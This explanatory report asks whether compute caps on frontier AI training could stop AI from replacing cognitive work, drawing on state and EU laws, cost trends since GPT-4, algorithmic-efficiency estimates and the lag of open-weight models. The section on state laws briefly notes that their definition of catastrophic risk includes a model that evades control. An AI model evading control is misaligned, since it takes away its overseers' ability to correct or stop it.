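# Can limits on frontier AI training stop AI from replacing cognitive work?

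## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The current ones are large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and can write, translate, program and do long stretches of office work. Only a few companies can afford to build them. Campaigners and some legislators want to cap or pause their development. Most of their reasons concern safety, but they often cite job loss too. The argument about jobs is that if companies stop training stronger models, AI will stop taking over cognitive work, which is work that people do mainly by reading, writing, calculating and judging.

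### Who makes the claim and who doubts it

PauseAI's *AI is not just coming for your job* makes its case directly to workers. PauseAI is a campaign group with chapters around the world, and the occupations it lists as threatened include lawyers, radiologists, translators and customer service staff. It wants internationally coordinated "binding limits on frontier AI development" and a pause that lasts until developers can prove to independent evaluators that their most dangerous systems are safe. Under that condition, the pause would end once the systems were shown to be safe, even if they could do an accountant's job. The organisers object to companies reshaping the economy without "showing their work", but they set no employment test and write that theirs is "not a campaign to save any one job".

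Other campaigners go further. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, which calls for a US protest on 20 October 2026, lists destroyed jobs alongside surveillance, climate damage and the danger to human life. More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, which shares its author with the 2026 book *Obsolete*, welcomes their statement but calls a pause button "a wholly inadequate response" and argues for ending the attempt to build labour-replacing machines altogether. That position at least addresses the complaint about replacing workers, since developers could not go ahead by passing a safety test.

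Many of the doubters think there is little to protect against yet. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) sorts opinion into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to substitute for a large part of white-collar labour within about a decade. The "patient" expect change to take several decades, because models remain unreliable and firms reorganise slowly, and they regard limits on AI's development or spread as premature and probably counterproductive. The "excited" expect AI to create more work than it removes. Tawil lists several responses to the alarmed scenario, including selectively slowing adoption, which would limit the use of AI but not its training.

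Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that American unions disagree about the claim. Building trades unions have fought moratoriums on data centres, whose construction employs their electricians, carpenters and plumbers, and their national coalition announced a partnership with OpenAI in March 2026. The president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union has argued that labour should instead unite against data centres because of the technology they make possible.

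Whether a limit on frontier AI training would do what its supporters hope depends on exactly what it restricts. This is separate from whether anyone should want a limit, which is what most of the dispute is about.

### Training compute

A model consists largely of parameters, numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For language models a rule of thumb gives a reasonable estimate:

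FLOP = 6 × parameters active per token × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula uses *active* parameters because many models send each token through only part of the network.

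DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, works this way. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty, licence requirement or ban applies. The thresholds now in law are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so DeepSeek-V3's estimated training compute is about a third of the lower one and a thirtieth of the higher. To reach 10^26 FLOP with the same design, DeepSeek would have needed to train on about 450 trillion tokens. The estimate covers only the main training run. Post-training, which is further training that adapts an existing model, usually adds far less compute. However, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from graded results, can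 add a lot.

### Inference

A model's parameters can stay fixed once training ends. Inference is running the trained model to get answers or work from it. It takes roughly two operations per active parameter per token, or 74 billion for each token that DeepSeek-V3 reads or writes. By that estimate, DeepSeek-V3's training run took as much arithmetic as processing 44 trillion tokens for users. A training cap forbids training above a compute threshold, but it doesn't stop people from running models that already exist.

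Extra inference can also make up for some missing training. A developer can let a model reason longer before it answers, or have it produce many answers and keep the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 in a system that uses extra inference. That hundredfold ratio is an illustration, not a measurement. But extra inference makes each answer more expensive, which weakens an employer's reason for preferring the model to a person.

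### Four routes by which capability spreads

An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-V3, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall the copies after publication, and a government could do so only by reaching every computer that holds one.

API access is paid use of a model that stays on the computers of its developer or a cloud company. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another.) The company can restrict use by turning a customer away, raising the price or retiring the model, but a training cap does not require it to do any of these.

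Many workplaces buy a wrapper, a product that adds data, instructions and software to a model made by someone else, instead of using the model directly. A wrapper for a law firm might search the firm's old contracts, pass the relevant clauses to the model with notes on house style, and file the draft that comes back. Ansari points out that a base model of modest ability can become a powerful agent once developers give it tools, lasting memory and a loop in which to use them. Wrappers can therefore keep improving for years even if the underlying model doesn't change.

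A specialised system is one trained or adapted for a single kind of work, such as translation or customer support. Developers may start with an open-weight model and post-train it on their own records. They may also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Either way, this training usually uses far less compute than any legal threshold.

### Substitution, assistance and job loss

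Whether people lose work because of any of this depends on what employers do with it. In a widely used model of that question, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a range of tasks instead of a list of jobs. The tasks run from N − 1 to N, in increasing order of people's advantage over machines. Machines can do every task up to a point, I, and people do the rest. Automation raises I, while new kinds of work raise N by adding tasks at the end where people's advantage is largest. In the simplest version, workers receive a share of income equal to N − I, and their total pay is that share multiplied by the value of the economy's output.

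Suppose workers' share of output starts at 60% and automation cuts it to 54%. If output stays the same, total pay falls by a tenth. If cheaper production raises output by about 11%, total pay returns to where it started. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the loss the displacement effect and the offset the productivity effect. They call the effect of new tasks for people the reinstatement effect. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites evidence from earlier technologies that new occupations add employment, particularly when an innovation augments work instead of automating it.

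Task substitution means AI doing a task that an employer used to pay a person to do. An accountant who uses AI to finish a reconciliation faster is still doing the reconciliation, so that is assistance. Substitution can also happen without eliminating a job. Tawil describes sales software that takes over prospecting and mass emails so that representatives can spend their time on pitches and demonstrations. At a supermarket with self-checkout, by contrast, one employee overseeing four kiosks can replace four cashiers, and the kiosks create too little new work to employ the others. Tawil expects this kind of job loss where demand for a product is relatively fixed. The outcome also depends heavily on how closely the tasks in a job are connected. A financial manager could have AI do the modelling and still make the investment decisions, but may want an analyst who can explain and debate the model's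 assumptions.

A fall in hiring may have several causes at once, so employment figures are a poor guide to which of these is happening. A Stanford preprint that Tawil cites found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. But Brookings describes research in which job postings in exposed occupations began falling before ChatGPT's release, which fits rising interest rates better than AI as the cause. Tasks are easier to check because one can give a model the work and look at the result.

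The task model also separates the tasks a machine can do from those it can do more cheaply than a worker, and employers automate only the second group. A training cap might keep the first group from growing, but it would not stop existing models from getting cheaper to run. The cap could even speed that up if companies moved chips from training to inference.

### What the thresholds in law require

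The European Union, California and New York have each written a compute threshold into law. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and Ansari lists that rule as in force in September 2026. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and took effect on 1 January 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*) and defines a frontier model the same way as California's law (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

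| Law | Threshold | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | In force | Publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework |
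| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Largely as in California, but with 72 hours to report an incident; developers with revenue above $500 million must also file a disclosure statement |

None of the three forbids training above its threshold. New York's wording comes closest, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But this is a filing rule: the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact people, and the developer also pays a share of the regulator's costs. Training caps would go much further and are still only proposals, including a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and bills in the US Congress.

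The two state laws don't treat job loss as a harm either. Both define catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Putting every translator in California out of work would not meet that definition.

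Inference does not count towards any of the thresholds. Ansari says the EU rule does not mention it, and the state laws count only the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other modifications. Some of the duties also cover how a model is used. California, for instance, requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in using their own models internally. But these duties apply only if the model has crossed the training threshold, however much work it does afterwards.

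The definitions also leave out most of the firms that bring AI into workplaces. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build on other firms' models, including through APIs, are not "frontier developers" under the RAISE Act. New York's original act covered models distilled from a frontier model, but Cooley notes that the amendment dropped that clause. A wrapper, or a small specialised system distilled from a large model, would ordinarily fall outside the definitions.

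These rules may change or be overridden. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. A House draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would have overridden state rules. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state rules to survive November's midterm elections, though a federal standard could follow.

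### Two questions for each case

*Can a released model already do the task?* If it can, a training cap comes too late to prevent substitution, and only something that changes access, price or permitted use could protect the work. The answer depends heavily on how much work counts as one task. Tawil reports two tests from March 2026 that illustrate this. In GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional assignments that take people about seven hours on average, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a human's 83% of the time. In the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects that take several days, the best system matched the human standard on 4.17% of projects. Newer models have since been released, but an employer who can divide a job into well-specified assignments will still be able to replace more of it with AI than one who needs somebody to run the whole project.

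*If not, how long would a training limit delay a model that can?* The answer depends on compute efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of training compute or money produces. Efficiency rises as algorithms and chips improve, so a model trained under the cap can eventually gain an ability that once required training above it. Suppose a model would need C FLOP of training today to do a task, the cap is K, and better algorithms halve the compute required every T months. The delay is then T × log2(C/K). If C is 10^26 and K is 10^25, the delay is about 40 months when the requirement halves every twelve months, and about 20 when it halves every six. Extra inference and better wrappers would shorten the delay. A cap might also lengthen it by slowing the research behind those efficiency gains, since researchers test new training methods by training models.

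## How GPT-4's level of ability became cheap, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its training run was the first to exceed 10^25 FLOP, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Less than two years later, customers could use models with the same scores on standard tests for under a hundredth of the price, and small models that run on a personal computer matched some of those scores. A training cap would not remove abilities that AI models already have, so what happened to GPT-4's abilities is a guide to what would happen to today's under a cap.

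### When other models matched it

The answer depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives GPT-4's scores at release on several:

- 86% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects
- 67% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems
- 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions on which guessing would score 25%
- a rating of 1,186 in Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers

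The table shows the first matches in Epoch AI's data. The training compute is a rough estimate, calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens from the developers' published figures.

| Date | Model | How it compared with GPT-4 | Training compute (FLOP) | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | – | More than 10^25 | $37.50 |
| 17 April 2024 | Mixtral 8x22B | First open-weight match on GPQA Diamond | Not published | $1.20 |
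| 18 April 2024 | Llama 3 70B | First open-weight match in Chatbot Arena | 6 × 10^24 | $0.89 |
| 24 June 2024 | Gemma 2 27B | First match on GPQA Diamond by a model that fits a consumer graphics card | 2 × 10^24 | $0.26 |
| 18 July 2024 | Mistral NeMo 12B | First match on GPQA Diamond by a model that fits an ordinary laptop | Not published | $0.13 |
| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | First open-weight match on MMLU | 4 × 10^25 | $3.50 |
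| 13 December 2024 | Phi 4 (14B) | 53% on GPQA Diamond, at the lowest price yet | 8 × 10^23 | $0.12 |
| 5 February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash (not open-weight) | Cheapest match on MMLU | Not published | $0.18 |

Some of GPT-4's scores were easy to match. A score of 33% on GPQA Diamond is not far above guessing, and OpenAI's cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo beat GPT-4's HumanEval score within three months. GPT-4's MMLU score was harder. The first open-weight model to match it, Llama 3.1 405B, came after sixteen months and used about four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in training compute, so a cap at that threshold would have blocked it. But Epoch AI points out that DeepSeek-V3, released five months later, performed as well or better with about a tenth of the compute. The cap might therefore have delayed an open-weight match by little more than five months.

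Memory limits which models a personal computer can run. Gemma 2's 27 billion parameters take up 54 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, but only about 14 if the user compresses them to 4 bits, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. Compressed the same way, Mistral NeMo takes up about 6. The best gaming card of the time had 24 gigabytes, enough for either compressed model. In Epoch AI's data, which end in February 2025, no model this small reached GPT-4's score on MMLU, a test that depends heavily on how many facts a model has stored.

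Small models have since followed the frontier quite closely. In a 2025 analysis that Longterm Wiki reproduces, Epoch AI found that one RTX 5090, a gaming card costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best had been six to twelve months earlier. It warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so these models may trail by somewhat longer in real work.

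### What the same ability costs to use

The price of matching GPT-4's MMLU score fell about 200-fold in 23 months. A task that takes 10,000 tokens, enough to read a long contract and summarise it, cost 37.5 cents at GPT-4's original price. At Gemini 2.0 Flash's price it cost about a fifth of a cent, which is negligible compared with a person's wage.

Much of the fall in price came early. On GPQA Diamond, the price of GPT-4's score fell 75-fold within a year, to $0.50 with Claude 3 Haiku, but only another fourfold over the next nine months. Customers who stayed with OpenAI's flagship saved much less. *Falling LLM token prices and what they mean for AI companies*, a 2024 newsletter, put the price drop from GPT-4 to GPT-4o at ninefold over 17 months, although GPT-4o was also the better model.

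Prices per token can mislead, because newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured the cost of running a whole benchmark. Between April 2024 and October 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year among the best-value models. On GPQA Diamond, it fell about 31-fold a year for the strongest group but only 1.7-fold for the weakest. So the cost of an ability may fall quickly while the ability is new, then more slowly once it is already very cheap.

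The same study found that the cost of running the benchmarks on each new generation of models stayed flat or rose, because developers had moved to larger models that reason for longer. Costs therefore fell steeply for employers whose tasks needed only GPT-4's ability, but not for those who always bought the strongest model. Competition may be bringing down the cost of the strongest models too. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen their token prices within six weeks.

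### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown's model explains why an ability spreads while the leaders keep their lead. A developer spends i dollars on training. The price performance of hardware, f_h, determines how many operations b that buys, and the efficiency of algorithms, f_a, determines what performance p comes out:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

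Both functions improve over time, and Pilz and colleagues call the combination compute efficiency. Their example is an image classifier with 93% accuracy on a standard test, which cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Rising efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less money to reach, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys more performance. Suppose an ability requires a certain level of performance. The largest spender can train a model with that ability first. As efficiency improves further, a mid-sized company can do the same, and eventually an individual can. By then, the largest spender has models with newer abilities that nobody else's models have.

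For a task of fixed difficulty, only the access effect matters. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a content filter that already catches most harmful phrases, which a better model would improve only slightly. The same is true of much office work. Once a model can match invoices to purchase orders almost without error, a stronger one won't do it noticeably better, but the price of using a model that good can keep falling until every firm finds it worth buying.

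The performance effect matters for tasks that no model can do yet. According to Globaia's reading of Epoch AI's index, which combines dozens of benchmarks, the best model's score rose from 122 for GPT-4 to 174 by mid-2026. Epoch AI calculated that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason before answering. A training cap is aimed at this kind of progress, and in the model's terms it limits b, not i. Cheaper chips would then help more companies train up to the cap but would not raise anyone's performance beyond it. Only better algorithms and data, through f_a, could do that.

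Some work has no fixed difficulty because it is competitive. Pilz and colleagues mention trading and law, where a small advantage over an opponent can be worth a lot. A law firm might keep paying for the strongest model long after a cheap one could write a competent brief.

The basic model assumes that spending stays constant, that everyone has the same algorithms, and that developers can use only what they train themselves. Leading developers have widened the gap between themselves and others by spending more, from about $4.6 million on GPT-3 in 2020 to a reported $100 million on GPT-4, and by keeping their best methods secret. APIs and open-weight releases narrow the gap by giving people access to models they could not have afforded to train.

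### How fast the training requirement falls

The compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year. Published estimates of the yearly fall range from about 3-fold to 60-fold. Epoch AI's survey *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists most of these estimates and their margins of error.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Range given | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
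| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 25 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | 15 months |
| Epoch AI's survey, author's best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 12 months |
| Scher, 2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 | 7 to 10 months |

The lowest figure, which is also the oldest, comes from Anson Ho and colleagues. They used models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the main training run on large amounts of text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many benchmarks on one scale and so captured some of the later improvements from post-training.

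Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimated how quickly the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls once some model has reached that level. For each level of a benchmark index, Scher found the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with the least training compute and fitted a line through them. The median fall across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by Scher's own judgement gave nearly 60-fold. This catch-up rate includes distillation and the benefit of knowing that something is possible, so it can be much faster than the rate at which better algorithms advance the frontier. The catch-up rate is the one to use for estimating how quickly existing abilities spread to workplaces.

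For the highest level in Scher's data that GPT-4 was the first to reach, the fall was 8.6-fold a year. At that rate, the total fall from March 2023 to July 2025 would be about 150-fold. By then, a version of LG's EXAONE 4.0 with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough for a phone, had passed the next level up.

Scher's method has obvious weaknesses. Each line rests on a handful of models, and the results for individual levels range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. A critic in the comments suspected that the result depended heavily on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability. Scher reran the analysis without them and got 44-fold instead of 60-fold, with the median unchanged. Developers may also have tuned later models to the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to inference. Still, the same critic forecast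 a fall of about 13-fold for one level over the year to September 2026. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a summary of Scher's work on its governance site. It is also behind the strictest proposed training cap, and a high rate is a problem for any fixed cap.

The statistical estimates have problems too. Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's survey, written by one of them, accepts a criticism that the true rate of progress could therefore be up to nine times slower. The estimates also depend on the performance target chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes better algorithms look unimportant, because early models could reach it with a bit more compute, while a hard target makes them look responsible for nearly all the progress.

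"Several-fold a year" is about as much as the evidence supports.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these rates rest on the assumption that an improvement helps a small developer as much as a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the benefit differs between them. Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and Fogelson's team trained small language models with and without the main innovations of that period, and the ones they tested made training less than 10 times more efficient. Adding other papers' estimates for innovations they had not tested still left the total under 100 times.

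Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The researchers compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16, and the advantage kept growing. When the researchers extended that trend to the training runs of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data produced 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the gain from better hardware.

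*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress so far has mostly favoured large training runs, and works through an extreme case in which a better algorithm adds nothing until a developer has enough compute to exploit it. If reality is close to this, a cap would slow algorithmic progress as well as stop larger runs. Gundlach and Fogelson's team acknowledge this, listing regulation among the limits on compute that could slow algorithmic progress.

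There are two reasons not to rely heavily on this result. First, the experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Second, a cap of 10^24 FLOP, though low by frontier standards, would still allow a run 100 million times larger than those for which the paper reports slow progress.

The results also seem hard to reconcile with how quickly small models caught up with GPT-4. Better data, which the experiments did not test, probably explains much of this. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from cleaner, better-chosen and increasingly synthetic training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining old and new data with old and new model designs from 2019 to 2025.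 Newer data made more difference than newer designs, but they call it naive to conclude that work on the models was much less important.

Distillation is the clearest case of better data helping small models. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from and used about 3% of the training compute. But distillation needs a stronger model to learn from. Under a cap on frontier training, distillation could improve small models only until they matched the best existing model.

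### Will cheap models converge on the best ones?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that they will, even if the largest companies keep increasing their spending. The paper compares a developer who always spends $1,000 on training, which buys about 10^20 FLOP at the start, with one who also starts at $1,000 but spends 3.6 times as much each year. Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, for both of them. Both train on the same kind of data, and a standard scaling law gives their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

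loss = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

C is training compute, adjusted for better algorithms. It grows about 3.9-fold a year for the small developer and 14-fold for the large one. But each further increase in C reduces the loss by less, and the loss can't fall below 1.7. With these numbers, the gap in loss between the two developers' models peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then shrinks to about 0.09 after ten, when the large developer is spending about 340,000 times as much as the small one.

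The gap closes sooner for people who use models than for those who train them, because the same price per token buys a better model every year. The data available in 2025 partly supported this. On a harder version of MMLU, models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens were catching up with the best models. In a comparison by number of parameters instead of price, the gap looked steady or even seemed to widen.

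The paper concludes that limits on compute may not be enough to keep frontier abilities from becoming ubiquitous, and that governments might have to regulate data, algorithms or research breakthroughs instead. It also finds that freezing the large developer's spending after five years would hardly change the gap. If that is right, a training cap would limit AI's abilities only slightly, and so would protect little cognitive work from being replaced.

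The later experiments with LSTMs and transformers call into question the assumption that both developers get the same 2.8-fold annual gain from algorithms. If the small developer gets only 1.35-fold a year, equivalent to the 20-fold gain per decade at 10^16 FLOP, the gap peaks at about 0.41 and is still about 0.30 after ten years. This case is pessimistic, since $1,000 buys far more than 10^16 FLOP, but it shows that convergence could take much longer.

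The paper itself raises a more basic objection. Its scaling law describes how well a model imitates a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data can teach a model things that are not in that text, and the law gives no reason to expect diminishing returns from these methods. *AI* (2026), a short brief on the paper from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, repeats this caveat. Reinforcement learning has become much more important since the original paper appeared.

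A small difference in loss can also make a large difference in how well a model does a job. The paper models a task with several steps by multiplying the chances of getting each one right, and finds that the leader's advantage lasts longer as the number of steps grows. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 20 steps without a mistake 36% of the time, compared with 12% for a model that gets each step right 90% of the time. The cheaper model may be good enough to answer a customer's question but a poor choice for a week-long project.

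## Open-weight models from DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3

Small models took more than a year to match some of GPT-4's scores, but the largest open-weight models follow the frontier much more closely. Since December 2024, most of the strongest open-weight models have come from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai). Most estimates put them three to ten months behind the best closed models, which people can use only on the developer's or a cloud company's computers. The open models have also taken far less compute to train, and a cap at 10^25 FLOP would have allowed most of them.

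### Size and training compute

| Release | Model | Parameters (active per token) | Training compute (FLOP) | Below 10^25? | Below 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 3.4 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 4.0 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 3.0 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes |
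| February 2026 | GLM-5 | 744 billion (40 billion) | 6.8 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion (13 billion) | 2.5 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 9.7 × 10^24 | Just | Yes |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Probably about 2 × 10^25 | Probably not | Almost certainly |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion (unknown) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
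| December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The compute figures for DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are Epoch AI's estimates. R1 is DeepSeek-V3 with further training in reasoning, which added less than a fifth to the total compute. The figures for Kimi K2, GLM-5 and the two V4 models are 6 times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens, as given in the developers' reports: *Kimi K2* (2025), *GLM-5* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

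DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated training compute is within 3% of the EU's threshold. The estimate leaves out post-training and some of the extra arithmetic that long documents require, so the total could be above the threshold.

It is harder to tell which thresholds Kimi K3 passed, because Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives the number of active parameters but not the number of training tokens. A model with 104 billion active parameters passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after 16 trillion tokens and California's threshold of 10^26 after 160 trillion. Moonshot used 15.5 trillion tokens for Kimi K2, and DeepSeek used 33 trillion for V4-Pro. If Kimi K3 also used 33 trillion, its training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of California's.

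The last two models in the table, Large 4 from the French company Mistral and Ergo from Amazon, come from outside China. The Next Web reported Mistral's release in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Amazon presents Ergo as an American alternative to the Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*.

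Leading closed models seem to have used much more compute. Epoch AI estimates 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, though it marks both figures as speculative. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, used about 5.8 × 10^24. It scored 148 on Epoch AI's capability index. Grok 4, released almost seven months earlier, scored 147, and GPT-5, released almost six months earlier, scored 150. The margins of error are several points wide, so the three are practically tied. If the compute estimates are roughly right, Moonshot reached that level with about a tenth of GPT-5's compute and about a hundredth of Grok 4's.

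Chinese developers trained models with less compute partly because US export controls have restricted their access to the best AI chips since 2022. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) quotes Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, as saying that the company could not simply scale up compute and so had to concentrate on research and efficiency. The controls are a partial test of what a training limit would do. Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier despite them, but American companies were free to keep advancing that frontier, and under a training limit they would not be.

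### How far behind the open models are

The capability lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. Estimates of the lag differ by several months, even for the same period.

| Comparison | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's capability index | October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI's capability index | May 2026 | 4 |
| Nine public benchmarks | First half of 2026 | 4 to 6 |
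| Eight private benchmarks | First half of 2026 | 8 to 10 |
| Epoch AI's furniture assembly test | September 2026 | About 7 |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

Epoch AI's index puts models and benchmarks on one scale. The analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, s, which determines how quickly scores rise with ability. A model of ability C should then have this score:

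score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Fitting the formula to all known results gives a value of C for every model, even if the models took different tests. In October 2025, the best open-weight models trailed by an average of 7 points, or three months. Between January and May 2026, they trailed by 8 points, or four months. This change is too small to show that the gap is widening.

The comparison of public and private benchmarks used a simpler method. It divided each benchmark's scores into steps, usually of five percentage points, then measured the time between the first closed model passing each step and the first open model passing it. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several steps in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed them in January 2025, so each counted as a lag of 4.3 months.

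The longer lag on private benchmarks probably means open-model developers tune their models to public tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. But part of the measured lag may come from how the models are hosted. People who run private benchmarks often send their questions to an outside host instead of the Chinese developer, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

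The lag also varies with the subject of the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber abilities, where Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model, and about seven months in working out how to assemble furniture from photographs. Developers of open models may have put less effort into these subjects than into programming. Before Kimi K3 came out, the UK AI Security Institute estimated the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten months a year earlier, according to *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*.

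Estimates of how far behind Kimi K3 is depend heavily on the index used. scaling01 put it only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index. On a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Artificial Analysis gives more than half of its index's weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, which developers can easily train for. Epoch AI's index accounts for how hard each benchmark is. Moonshot ran all its own tests at Kimi K3's highest reasoning setting, which uses more tokens than many customers would pay for.

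Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, see the gap between open and closed models shrinking. They divide recent progress into three periods, which began with early chatbots, reasoning models and agents, and find that open models took about half as long to catch up in each period as in the one before. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the first good agent. But the trend is based on only three points, each measured with a different set of benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the latest set, but Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable for their own daily work.

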